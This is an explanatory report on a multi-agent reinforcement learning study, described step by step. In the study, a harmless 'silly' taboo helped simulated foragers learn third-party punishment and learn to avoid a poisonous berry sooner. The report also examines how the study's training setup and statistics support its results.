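# How a harmless taboo sped up learning to punish in multi-agent reinforcement learning

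## Learning agents, social norms and pointless rules

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes computer simulations in which foragers learned to avoid a poisonous berry sooner when a harmless berry was also taboo. In these simulations, eating a taboo berry marks the eater as punishable. For part of the training period, groups with the extra taboo also collected more reward in total, even after subtracting the reward they gave up to punish one another. The researchers attribute this to practice, because two taboos produced more offenders early on and so more chances to learn how to punish.

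### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic cycle. The agent receives an observation of its environment, its policy maps that observation to an action, and the environment returns a new observation. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. In the berry experiments, an observation is a small window of coloured pixels, an action is something like stepping forward or turning left, and eating an ordinary berry brings a few points.

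Reward covers only the present moment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes it from value, which is the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from a given situation onwards. A bare patch of ground yields no reward, but it has a good deal of value if there are berries just beyond it. Value also depends on how heavily later rewards count. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every time step of delay:

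V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Köster and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so a point received ten steps from now counts for about 0.90 of a point received now, and a point received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 (own arithmetic).

Each agent is a neural network that outputs an action and an estimate of the value of its current situation at every step. If the rewards that follow are better or worse than the estimate, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve both the estimate and the next choice of action. Over a very large number of steps, the agents go from acting randomly to foraging competently.

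The hard part is working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss, a problem called credit assignment. If an agent takes a hundred actions and then starts to lose points, the number it receives doesn't show which action caused the loss. It is much easier to learn from a loss that immediately follows its cause than from one that comes after many other events.

Learning is harder when several agents learn at once. Each forager's environment includes the other foragers, whose behaviour changes as they learn, a problem called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy stays the same. For example, a forager that habitually eats a taboo berry would gain little by stopping early in training, when its neighbours punish more or less at random. Once they have learned to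 pick out offenders, the same habit loses it much more reward. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a moving target problem that also complicates credit assignment, because an agent's rewards depend partly on what the others are doing. The guarantees that a single learner will eventually settle on a good policy also no longer hold. Köster and colleagues therefore had to train many groups separately and compare the averages to see how they would behave.

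The agents do not share rewards or network weights. Each learns from its own experience to increase its own reward, much like a player in a noncooperative game. None starts with a representation of norms, violations or punishment.

### What counts as a norm

The definition of a norm in this research comes from *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), by Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the berry study, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They treat social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour, which designate some acts as good and others as bad. The evaluations are social because people expect any representative member of the community to share them, so a private dislike is not a norm. When behaviour in the community settles into a stable pattern that follows these evaluations, Hadfield and Weingast call the result a normative social order.

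In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, the preprint of the berry study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) turned this into something a computer can run. Their version has a classification scheme, shared by the whole group, that labels every act as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme that penalises whoever commits a punishable act. The simulated world supplies the labels, and the agents have to do the punishing.

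Why the classification has to be shared is clearest from a small model that Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, built around one seller and two buyers. Each buyer pays a price P. By delivering badly to one of them, the seller can save the cost c of doing the job properly. There are no courts or police, and all a buyer can do is refuse to trade for one period. Every buyer who stays away costs the seller next period's margin of P − c, discounted by a factor δ. If k buyers stay away, then, cheating fails to pay only when

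c < k × δ(P − c)

With a price of 10, a cost of 5.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 (this report's own illustrative figures), losing one buyer costs the seller 4.05 in discounted profit. That is less than the 5.5 it saves by cheating, so it cheats. Losing both buyers would cost it 8.1, so it delivers. Deterring the seller therefore requires the buyer who wasn't cheated to stay away too. But the two buyers may honestly disagree about what counts as bad delivery, and in the model neither can see how the other judges. They can act together only if both learn from a common source which deliveries are wrongful.

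Third-party punishment is punishment by someone whom the offence did not harm. It ranges from a disapproving look to expulsion or violence. Köster and colleagues describe it as characteristic of human societies and absent among other primates, whose cooperation they describe as much more limited and rooted in reciprocity. Third-party punishment seems odd because the punisher loses something by punishing and gains nothing directly. Hadfield and Weingast point to a literature on why people do it anyway. In the berry experiments, the designers gave agents a reward for punishing offenders rather than trying to settle that question.

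Complying with a food taboo takes different skills from enforcing it. An agent can comply once it knows which berry to avoid. Enforcement requires it to spot an offender, get close and punish it, but not to know what the offender ate, because offenders in the berry world change colour as seen by other agents. Agents can comply without respecting rules, since they only have to avoid what the classification makes punishable. Self-interested agents will learn to do that only if the group punishes reliably.

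### Important rules and silly rules

Many norms have an obvious use, but others seem to have none. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these silly rules, a deliberately shocking name. They call a rule important if one person following it directly benefits somebody else. For example, when a driver keeps to the speed limit, other people are less likely to have an accident. A silly rule brings nobody any such direct material benefit. If someone goes out without a required head covering, observers may take offence and may punish that person, but the bare head itself does the observers no material harm.

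Such rules can require men to wear trousers and never skirts, bar certain words and hand gestures from polite company, dictate which colours people wear to a funeral, reserve some tasks for the right hand, or forbid eating an animal that another community eats. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how well a newcomer agent picks up a community's hidden norms, still uses the term "silly rules".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss at length an example from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke unless they are in storage. Over one season, the ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips. The men shot nine of them and killed most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes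 his arrows much too long and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

"Silly" refers only to a rule's effect on material welfare. As the Awá case shows, silly rules can carry deep religious or moral meaning, and people treat violations as serious.

Silly rules are puzzling because following them takes time or means giving something up, and punishing those who break them takes effort and may invite trouble. A society that dropped all its silly rules and kept the important ones would apparently get the same benefits with less effort and sacrifice. Köster and colleagues accept that some silly rules may signal group membership, or may survive because people copy customs without knowing which ones matter, but they doubt that this explains why there are so many.

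The poisonous berry harms only the agent that eats it, so a taboo on it brings the other agents no direct benefit and would not strictly count as an important rule under the original 2018 definition (this is an inference from the definitions; neither paper discusses it). The berry papers use a wider definition, under which a rule is important if it directly affects welfare, including the welfare of the person who obeys it. Because eating the berry has no victim besides the offender, all punishment of offenders in the berry world is third-party punishment.

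### Why learning agents and not a payoff matrix

Most formal work on the evolution of norms uses game theory, and most of those models represent interactions as a payoff matrix. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain the idea in a post on DeepMind's website that has the same title as their paper. With two players and two possible actions, there are four outcomes, and the matrix lists what each is worth to the players. In a matrix for a food taboo, one player might eat or abstain and the other punish or ignore. Such a model can be very informative about whether punishing is worthwhile. But it treats punishing as a single choice, so a player who decides to punish always succeeds, even if the decision is unwise.

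To punish in the berry world, an agent has to pick out a differently coloured agent among the pixels it receives, move towards it while it moves too, turn to face it, and fire a beam. The sequence is different every time, and at the start of training the agents can do none of it. This has several consequences that a matrix game would leave out or have to add by hand. Chasing an offender takes time that the agent could have spent eating, so a clumsy punisher has less reason to punish. Mistakes such as hitting an innocent agent arise from incomplete learning, whereas other models would add them as random noise. The skills also have to develop in a certain order, because no agent has a reason to comply until another has learned to punish. And since punishing takes the same skills whichever taboo the offender broke, what agents learn from one taboo can carry over to another.

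The practice explanation depends on this last feature. If punishing were a single choice that always worked, agents couldn't get better at it by practising on extra offenders. Köster and colleagues say their result is possible only because the simulation focuses on learning. That is fair for this mechanism, but not for the value of silly rules in general. In their earlier simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a different benefit, related to information, in a model where members either always punish or never do.

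The post also argues that a modeller using game theory must know or assume how individual choices combine into payoffs. Learning agents remove some of this requirement, but by no means all of it. The berry world's designers still had to choose a learning algorithm and decide how much reward an agent loses and gains by punishing, and how much it loses by being punished. The results could depend on any of these choices.

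### Publication history

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield posted their simulation online in November 2018, and it appeared in 2019 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Raphael Köster, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Gillian Hadfield and Joel Leibo released the first version of the berry study as a preprint in January 2020. Richard Everett and Laura Weidinger had joined them by June 2021, when Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) presented *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* at an online conference. By then they had added tests of what individual agents had learned. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the final paper on 12 January 2022, with "spurious normativity" in place of "silly rules" in the title. The preprint and the PNAS paper report identical test statistics for the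 main comparison between one taboo and two, so it seems safe to infer that both report the same training runs. They should count as one experiment, not as a study and its replication.

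## The berry world and why a taboo on poison helps there

The agents forage for coloured berries scattered across a rectangle 33 squares wide and 12 high. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and then the world resets. Köster and colleagues trained the agents in populations of 12 and drew 8 at random for each episode, so an agent's neighbours vary from one episode to the next. At every step, each agent can move, turn or fire a punishing beam at a nearby agent.

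### The grid and the poison

Every object in the world takes up one pixel. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 pixels centred on itself. The world is 12 squares high, so the window covers at most 180 of its 396 squares (own arithmetic). If the other seven agents are spread out evenly, at most about three of them will be in view.

There are 24 types of berry, and each keeps its own colour in every episode. An agent eats a berry by stepping onto its square, which earns 4 points. Berries grow back at random, but fast enough that the agents hardly compete for them. This simplifies the experiment, because a taboo can't help the group by making the agents share better or by preventing overharvesting.

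One type, the pink berry, is poisonous. It earns 4 points like the others, and only its colour distinguishes it when eaten. The poison takes effect 100 steps later, and after that each berry the agent eats earns 1 point instead of 4. Neither the poisoned agent nor the others can see that it is poisoned.

Köster and colleagues do not mention any recovery from poisoning, and in the 2021 version of the study they defined the time an agent spends poisoned as the steps after it eats its first poisonous berry. That definition makes sense only if the effect lasts, so a poisoned agent presumably stays poisoned until the world resets.

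### The agents and their training

A population consists of 12 neural networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. In each network, the first layers pick out spatial patterns in the window, and two more layers combine them into more abstract features. A long short-term memory (LSTM) then carries information from one step to the next, so an agent can in principle respond to something no longer in view, such as a berry it ate a while ago.

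Köster and colleagues ran 64 copies of the world in parallel and split each agent's experience into sequences of 100 steps. Each agent trained for about a billion steps, or roughly a million episodes (own arithmetic, from their remark that 200 million steps are a fifth of training).

The updates follow a method that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed for collecting experience on many machines at once. By the time a sequence reaches the learner, the network may have changed a little, and the method reweights the experience to correct for this. When no correction is necessary, the learner moves its value estimate for the start of an n-step sequence towards this target:

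target = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(situation at step n)

Rewards within the sequence count directly toward the target. Later rewards count only through V, the network's estimate of how good its situation is when the sequence ends. If V doesn't reflect a later loss, the target won't either, which matters a great deal for the poison.

### The three conditions and the mark

Each population trained in one condition only. In the no-rules condition, no berry is taboo, so no agent is ever marked and firing the beam never earns a reward. In the important-rule condition, the pink berry is taboo. The silly-rule condition keeps that taboo and adds one on a harmless berry. The agents' bodies, the beam and the poison are the same in all three conditions.

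An offender changes colour immediately, but it cannot see its own mark. Köster and colleagues say this reflects the idea that a violation is in the eye of the beholder. They also noted a practical reason in the 2021 version: agents that could see their own marks would have a trivial credit assignment problem, because the colour would change at the moment of eating.

The environment does the labelling, while the agents do the punishing. Köster and colleagues compare this split to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label acts as unlawful and citizen juries declared violators outlaws. Iceland had no public enforcers. Ordinary people had a duty to shun outlaws, and could take their property or even kill them without repercussions.

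In the important-rule condition, an offence might play out as follows (the timings are illustrative). At step 200 an agent steps onto a pink berry, gains 4 points and keeps foraging. Its marked colour now shows as a pixel in the window of a second agent six squares away. The second agent approaches, faces the offender and fires at step 212. The offender loses 35 points. The second agent loses 20 points for using the beam and gains 35 for hitting a marked agent, a net gain of 15. The offender's colour then returns to normal, and other agents no longer gain by shooting it until it eats another pink berry.

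As far as the description of the world shows, punishment doesn't cure the poison, so the offender's berries still drop to 1 point each at step 300, on top of the punishment. Punishment can help the offender only by changing what it does the next time it comes across a pink berry.

The mark also seems to be all or nothing, since Köster and colleagues describe only a single mark that disappears after punishment. If so, an already marked agent risks no extra punishment by eating a second taboo berry before another agent punishes it.

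### When punishing pays

The payoffs from a successful hit depend on whether the target is marked:

| Target of the beam | Change for the user | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Agent that is not marked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Suppose an agent fires at a neighbour that is marked with probability p. Its expected gain from a hit is

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

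This is positive only if p is greater than 20/35, or about 0.57 (own arithmetic). An agent therefore has to be right about its targets more than four times in seven, even before counting any time it loses. In the main text, Köster and colleagues say the 20-point penalty applies to every use of the beam, but in the methods section they say it applies only to shots that hit. If it also applies to misses, the probability of hitting a marked agent with any given shot must exceed 0.57.

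An agent could at times do well by simply shooting whoever is nearest. If every agent eats berries at random and nobody punishes, after 20 berries each agent has a 57% chance of having eaten a pink one, assuming the 24 types are equally common (own arithmetic). Beyond that point, blind shooting brings a net reward. But each hit on a marked agent removes a mark, so the more agents shoot, the fewer marked targets are left. To keep gaining reward from its beam, an agent has to learn to tell the colours apart.

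If a chase costs an agent k uneaten berries at 4 points each, the condition becomes

p > (20 + 4k) / 35

With one lost berry the agent needs to be right 69% of the time, and with three it needs 91%. If the chase loses it four berries, it ends up worse off even when the target is certain to be marked (own arithmetic). A poisoned agent loses only 1 point for each berry it misses, so it can miss up to 14 berries while chasing a marked agent and still come out ahead. The payoffs suggest that poisoned agents would be more willing to punish, other things being equal, but Köster and colleagues do not report whether they were.

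Deterrence requires much less accuracy than punishing does. A pink berry earns 4 points and a punished agent loses 35, so an agent does better to leave the berry alone if eating it raises its chance of being punished by more than 4/35, or about 11 percentage points (own arithmetic, ignoring the poison and discounting). If agents shoot indiscriminately, eating the berry does not raise that chance. Misdirected punishment therefore weakens the incentive to comply, in addition to losing the group 55 points each time.

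Köster and colleagues deliberately made agents lose a lot of reward for firing the beam, so that punishing wouldn't be too attractive. They suggest this loss could stand in for a group's disapproval of people who punish the innocent, which the model leaves out.

Even a correct punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off, the value of five healthy berries. That figure includes the punisher's 35-point reward, which Köster and colleagues allow may stand for an intrinsic motive, such as the satisfaction of seeing an offender punished. If so, a measure of material welfare alone would exclude the reward, and the group would lose 55 points from a correct punishment, the same as from a misdirected one (own arithmetic).

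### The harm is large but hard to trace

Agents without a taboo ignore the poison even though it appears to do them considerable harm. Suppose an agent eats one berry every ten steps, choosing among the 24 types at random. Over a full episode it would eat 100 berries, worth 400 points if it stayed healthy. On average, it would be poisoned for about 66 of them and lose 3 points on each, or roughly 200 points in all, which is half of what it could have earned (own arithmetic, as are the other figures based on this example). It would give up almost nothing by avoiding the poison, since it could eat 23 other types of berry.

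Discounting reduces the harm, but a loss 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight. For an agent that would otherwise stay healthy, losing 3 points every ten steps from then on is equivalent to losing about 11 points at the moment of eating. An agent that keeps eating at random would probably have poisoned itself later anyway, so the berry does it less harm, about 8 points. Both figures are well above the 4 points the berry earns, so eating the first pink berry of an episode usually lowers an agent's total discounted reward.

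The hard part is finding out which berry was the mistake. In the 100 steps between eating the pink berry and the first reduced reward, the agent in the example eats about nine other berries of various colours. It may also hit another agent or be hit itself. As Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, the usual method gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. This method cannot skip unrelated events, so each of them adds noise. Early in training, when agents fire their beams more or less at random, a single hit takes 35 points from the target, about four times the discounted harm from the berry.

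A second problem is that nearly every agent gets poisoned. A random selection of 50 berries includes at least one pink one about 88% of the time. An agent that forages at random therefore has few episodes without poisoning to compare with the rest. To the agent, berries seem to become less rewarding as an episode goes on.

Most pink berries also do no harm, because only the first one an agent eats in an episode hurts it. Our random forager eats about four per episode. If the network fails to distinguish the first from the rest, it has to detect an average penalty of about 2 points per pink berry, amid random losses of 20 and 35 points. Köster and colleagues do not discuss this dilution of the penalty, which follows from treating the poisoning as permanent within an episode.

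Each training sequence is 100 steps long, and the poison takes 100 steps to work. The sequence in which an agent eats its first pink berry therefore ends before the poison affects its rewards, regardless of where the sequence starts. In the target given earlier, the harm can then appear only in the last term, the network's estimate of the agent's situation at the end of the sequence.

For that estimate to be right, the agent's memory must contain some trace of the pink berry, and the network must have learned that this trace means poor rewards ahead. Storing the trace brings little benefit until the value estimate uses it, which can't happen until the trace is there. Espeholt and colleagues' method passes the state of the memory from one sequence to the next, so the trace could carry over. Judging by how the method handles sequences, though, each one begins with a fixed memory, so a later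 reward that is lower than expected can't directly correct what the network stored before the sequence began. The agents can learn about the poison in principle, but the training gives them very little help.

### Other learners might manage without the taboo

Some learning algorithms handle long delays much better. Raposo and colleagues showed this with agents using the same IMPALA method. In one of their tests, a game called Catch, the player moves a paddle to catch falling balls and earns a point for each. The standard agent learned this easily. The researchers then withheld all the points until the end of the episode, so an agent that caught 7 of the 20 balls received 7 points on the last step and nothing before. After 200 million steps, the standard agent caught only 13 of the 20 on average.

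They gave another version of the agent a record of every situation it had been in during the episode. An additional network learned to explain each reward as the sum of two parts, one due to the current situation and one due to earlier situations:

r_t ≈ b(s_t) + g(s_t) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_{t−1})]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, b is the contribution of the present, and c is the contribution of a past situation. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether the past matters at this moment. Once the agent has learned c, it receives c as an extra reward as soon as it enters a situation, without waiting for the real reward. This version caught all 20 balls after 60 million steps. It also reached human performance on the Atari game *Skiing*, which has a long delay before the reward and which the standard agent failed to learn.

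*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) had already introduced another solution, Temporal Value Transport. This algorithm uses the agent's memory to credit distant past actions for later rewards, and it works on tasks whose delays are extremely difficult for conventional agents.

A forager with one of these additions might learn to avoid the pink berry without any taboo. This is far from certain, because Raposo and colleagues' method assumes that past situations affect the reward at only one later moment, whereas the poison reduces the reward from every later berry. Still, their results are a reason to attribute the difficulty of the no-rules condition to the particular kind of agent and its settings. A taboo helps less when learners are better at tracing delayed harm, and it might add little for those that do this well.

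### What the taboo changes for a learner

Once the neighbours are competent punishers, a taboo avoids most of these obstacles. In the example above, the punishment arrived 12 steps after the pink berry was eaten. Discounted to the moment of eating, the 35-point punishment comes to about 31 points, compared with 8 to 11 for the poison (own arithmetic). On average, only one other berry comes between eating the taboo berry and being punished. If the cuts between training sequences fall at random, the two events also have an 88% chance of being in the same sequence, where the network's update can connect them directly.

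The taboo is also more consistent than the poison. An agent that is already poisoned loses nothing more to the poison by eating a second pink berry, but it is marked again if someone has punished it since the first. The threat of punishment therefore continues through the long part of the episode in which the agent can learn nothing more from the poison.

The punishment in the berry world works much like the extra reward in Raposo and colleagues' method, though this comparison is an inference. Both give the agent a signal close in time to the action that deserves it. The extra reward comes from an additional network inside the agent, while the punishment comes from its neighbours.

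The taboo can work without any agent understanding the poison. Köster and colleagues compare this with human food customs such as soaking maize in an alkaline solution. Eating maize over a long period without this treatment damages health. Many cultures that depend on maize routinely soak it, often without understanding why it helps.

### The results with and without the taboo

Agents in the no-rules condition never learned to avoid the poison. The fraction of time they spent poisoned did not decrease during training, and Köster and colleagues conclude that learning about the berry unaided was "prohibitively hard". In the important-rule condition, the time spent poisoned quickly fell below the no-rules level.

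To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues took copies of them from different points in training and put each one alone in a room with a single object. Unlike agents trained without the taboo, those trained with it learned to avoid a pink berry even when nobody was around to punish them. This makes it unlikely that they were poisoned less often merely because they were busy chasing others and ate less of everything.

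Collective return is a stricter test, because a group can avoid poison without benefiting. In a two-page conference abstract from 2020, Köster and colleagues pointed out that agents could avoid pink berries by standing still or moving more slowly, which would keep them healthy but leave them with little food. Punishing also lowers the group's return. The taboo therefore raises collective return only if the gain from avoiding poison exceeds the losses from punishing and from gathering less food.

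In the first phase of training, collective return rose as the agents stopped shooting at random. Misdirected punishment disappeared fastest in the no-rules condition, as one would expect, since shooting is never rewarded there. Learning is harder under the taboo because agents must stop shooting some neighbours and learn to shoot others. But after this first phase, Köster and colleagues found that collective return was higher in the important-rule condition than in the no-rules condition, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

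The payoffs make this plausible. A correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points. An agent gets 3 more points for a berry eaten while healthy than for one eaten while poisoned, so the group recovers this loss if the punishment leads agents to eat about seven berries while healthy that they would otherwise have eaten while poisoned (own arithmetic). A misdirected punishment would need about 19 such berries to break even, as would a correct one if the punisher's 35-point reward isn't counted.

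Seven berries is a small number compared with the roughly 66 that the random forager in the earlier example ate per episode while poisoned. Keeping that forager healthy for an episode would save the group around 200 points, enough to offset ten correct punishments. If the forager learns to comply, the group keeps saving those points in later episodes without punishing it again. The group also loses fewer points to punishment as agents learn to comply, because there are fewer offenders.

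Köster and colleagues plotted the average for each condition with its standard error, but they report no significance test comparing the no-rules condition with the important-rule condition. Their tests in the empty room covered 15 populations with the taboo and only five without. These limits hardly matter for the poisoning result, because one group of agents improved and the other didn't. The size of the difference in collective return is less certain, because it depends on how much reward poisoning and punishment take away.

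## What changed when a harmless berry was also taboo

Agents learned to punish faster when a harmless berry was also taboo, even though this taboo protects nobody's health and every correct punishment for breaking it lowers the group's total by 20 points. The extra taboo also gives the agents more to learn, because they have two colours to avoid. In the preprint, Köster and colleagues describe the naive expectation that agents would learn a simpler set of rules faster.

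Punishing agents for eating the harmless berry could waste a considerable share of the group's reward. Suppose eight agents forage at random and eat 100 berries each, as in the earlier example. Together they eat about 33 pink berries and 33 harmless taboo berries. If other agents punished every harmless offence, the group would lose about 670 points per episode, roughly a fifth of the 3,200 it could earn in perfect health (own arithmetic). The real loss would be smaller, since an agent that is already marked seems to face no further penalty for offending again.

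As Köster and colleagues point out, the agents also can't tell which taboo is useful unless they have worked out what the poison does.

The researchers hypothesised that the harmless taboo would raise collective return. They compared 15 populations in the important-rule condition with 15 in the silly-rule condition, which had both taboos. The silly-rule populations had a higher collective return for part of the training period.

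### The order in which the agents learned

Köster and colleagues counted events such as punishments in each episode and plotted the averages against the number of training steps. These curves show when each behaviour appeared.

The populations first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, which produced the early rise in collective return described above.

Punishment of marked agents, by contrast, rose strongly at first and later declined, and there was more of it with two taboos than with one. Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as growing skill at punishing. The share of time that agents spent marked fell steadily throughout, which fits this interpretation. If punishment had risen only because agents got better at foraging and so ate more taboo berries, they would have spent more time marked. We can infer that punishers were probably catching them sooner.

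Time spent marked is ambiguous too, because it can fall either when agents stop offending or when they offend as often as before but their neighbours punish them promptly. The number of taboo berries eaten helps distinguish the two. It fell at the same time as the number of successful punishments, which suggests that punishments became rarer because there were fewer offenders. Köster and colleagues conclude that a population has to learn enforcement before its members can learn compliance.

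Agents with one taboo and agents with two differed most clearly in how many taboo berries they ate. Early on, agents with two taboos ate more, as expected with twice as many forbidden types. A random forager that eats 100 berries will eat about eight taboo berries instead of four (own arithmetic). But once the count started to fall, it fell faster with two taboos and ended up lower than with one, even though there were more rules to break.

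That total includes both types of taboo berry when there are two taboos, but only pink berries when there is one. If the total ended up lower with two taboos, it follows from these definitions that the number of pink berries did too.

Agents with two taboos also spent less time poisoned. In their conference abstract, Köster and colleagues describe this benefit as consistent, unlike the benefit for collective return. Only the first pink berry of an episode does any harm, so an agent can reduce its time poisoned only by eating that berry later or avoiding pink berries altogether.

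### The gain in collective return

Less poison doesn't necessarily mean more reward. If shots that miss lose no points, the payoffs imply that a group's collective return in an episode is

R = 4H + P − 20C − 55M

H is the number of berries that agents eat while healthy, P is the number they eat while poisoned, C is the number of correct punishments and M is the number of misdirected ones (own derivation). A harmless taboo can raise R by reducing M, or by leading agents to eat some berries while healthy that they would otherwise have eaten while poisoned. But it can lower R by adding punishments or by making agents eat less.

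Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal time bins and averaged each population's collective return within each bin. They then compared the two conditions with a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages against the variation within each group. Three bins showed a significant advantage for two taboos:

| Bin in the 2022 paper | Bin in the preprint | t(28) | p | p × 10 | Effect size d |
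|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 3rd | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| 5th | 4th | 3.26 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 6th | 5th | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

(The last two columns are own arithmetic.)

The 28 in brackets is the number of degrees of freedom, which is the 30 populations minus one for each condition. Köster and colleagues treated each population as a single data point because agents that train together affect one another. Separately counting all 180 agents per condition would have made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

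The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the two conditions did equally well. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing training runs, explains why ten tests need a stricter threshold than one. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a single test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one (own arithmetic). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. The p-values for the fourth and fifth bins meet that threshold, but the sixth bin's doesn't.

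The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread among populations within a condition. With 15 populations on each side, it follows directly from the t-value:

d = t × √(2/15)

A d of 1.4 is large. If returns are normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions, a randomly chosen population with two taboos would have a higher return than a randomly chosen one-taboo population about 85% of the time. For the fifth and sixth bins, the figures are about 80% and 73% (own arithmetic). The effect sizes are rough estimates, and a 95% confidence interval for the largest runs from about 0.6 to 2.2. They are probably also somewhat too high, because these three bins stand out for having the largest differences.

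Also, d does not measure the gain in points. Even a small gain in reward will produce a large d if populations in the same condition earn almost identical amounts.

### How far to trust 15 populations

Fifteen populations per condition was a lot for the field at the time. Colas and colleagues note that every paper in an earlier review of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) had used five training runs or fewer. So few runs can give misleading results, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) showed with ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. When the researchers split them into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

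Colas and colleagues give a similar warning. They compared two algorithms with five runs each and got a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms performed equally well. The sixth bin's p-value of 0.022 is not much smaller, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The fourth bin's result is much harder to attribute to luck.

The choice of test also matters a little. Köster and colleagues probably used the ordinary t-test, which assumes equal spread in both conditions, because they report 28 degrees of freedom. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, a variant, when the spread may differ. With groups of equal size, Welch's test gives the same t-values but can reduce the degrees of freedom to as few as 14. At 14, the p-values would be about 0.0015, 0.006 and 0.03, and only the fourth bin would remain significant after the correction (own arithmetic). The true p-values probably lie between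 these and those from the ordinary t-test.

### Two sets of bin numbers

The preprint and the 2022 PNAS paper report the same statistics for different bins. In the preprint, Köster and colleagues place the benefit in the third, fourth and fifth bins but label the last of the three tests "6th". The April 2021 version has the same slip. The PNAS paper places the benefit in the fourth, fifth and sixth bins.

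Each bin covers about 100 million steps, so the benefit falls between roughly 300 and 600 million steps under the 2022 numbering and between 200 and 500 million under the preprint's (own arithmetic). Either way, the gain comes in the middle of training. Somebody probably counted the bins from zero at first and later corrected this. That is a guess, but anyone can check it against the learning curves the researchers have published.

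### What "sped up" means

The harmless taboo sped up learning in that populations reached a higher collective return earlier. After 500 million steps, groups with two taboos had a higher return than groups with one. After a billion steps, they were healthier, but their return was not significantly higher.

Either condition could have kept a modest advantage until the end, even though there was no statistically significant difference in the later bins. Colas and colleagues explain that a test can miss a real difference if there are too few runs. With 15 populations per condition, a true difference of half a standard deviation would reach the 0.05 threshold only about a quarter of the time (own arithmetic).

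Testing each bin separately also doesn't show whether the extra taboo's benefit in the middle of training outweighs any losses before and after it. Early in training, agents with two taboos break more rules and punish each other more, and the harmless taboo has had little time to help.

### The standing cost of a harmless taboo

However well the agents learn, a harmless taboo still reduces their reward, because agents that comply skip berries that are safe to eat. An agent that never replaced the berries it skipped would lose about four per episode, or 17 points. For eight agents this comes to around 130 points, about 4% of what they could earn (own arithmetic). The actual loss should be smaller because berries are plentiful and 22 other types are neither poisonous nor taboo.

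Offences are also unlikely to stop completely. The training method gives agents a small incentive to act unpredictably so that they keep exploring, and even experienced agents therefore probably eat a taboo berry occasionally. If agents broke the harmless taboo five times per episode and their neighbours punished every offence, the group would lose 100 points (own arithmetic) without any benefit to health.

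The benefit of adding a harmless taboo shrinks if populations with one taboo catch up. Once they also punish well and mostly avoid the pink berry, a second taboo prevents less poisoning, but agents that obey it still give up the harmless berry.

In the conference abstract, Köster and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the harmless taboo raised collective return only in the middle of training. One is the "dead-weight cost" of maintaining a norm with no direct material function. The other is that agents may avoid poison partly by moving more slowly.

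Successful punishments eventually became less frequent with two taboos than with one, so late in training the groups with two taboos lost less reward to them. Correct punishments therefore can't explain why the advantage faded. The remaining explanations in the formula for R are that agents ate fewer berries in total or misdirected more punishment, unless the advantage persisted but was too small to detect. Eating less could easily explain the fading. If each of the eight agents ate five fewer berries per episode while healthy, the group would lose 160 points (own arithmetic). The evidence therefore favours lost foraging over reward lost to punishing offenders, but this is an inference from averages that Köster and colleagues did not test.

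Köster and colleagues changed their assessment of these costs between the 2021 version and the final paper. In 2021, they wrote that the benefit of learning important rules faster "can easily outweigh" the dead-weight loss, but they also called the costs a "strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. In the final paper, they still say the benefit can outweigh the loss, but they removed the word "easily" and the remark about a counterweight.

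### Relapses into misdirected punishment

In the preprint, Köster and colleagues report another benefit of the harmless taboo. Some populations with only one taboo relapsed into widespread misdirected punishment after learning to stop it, but no population with two taboos did. This may be why the preprint's title describes enforcement and compliance as "stable", a word that isn't in the 2021 and 2022 titles.

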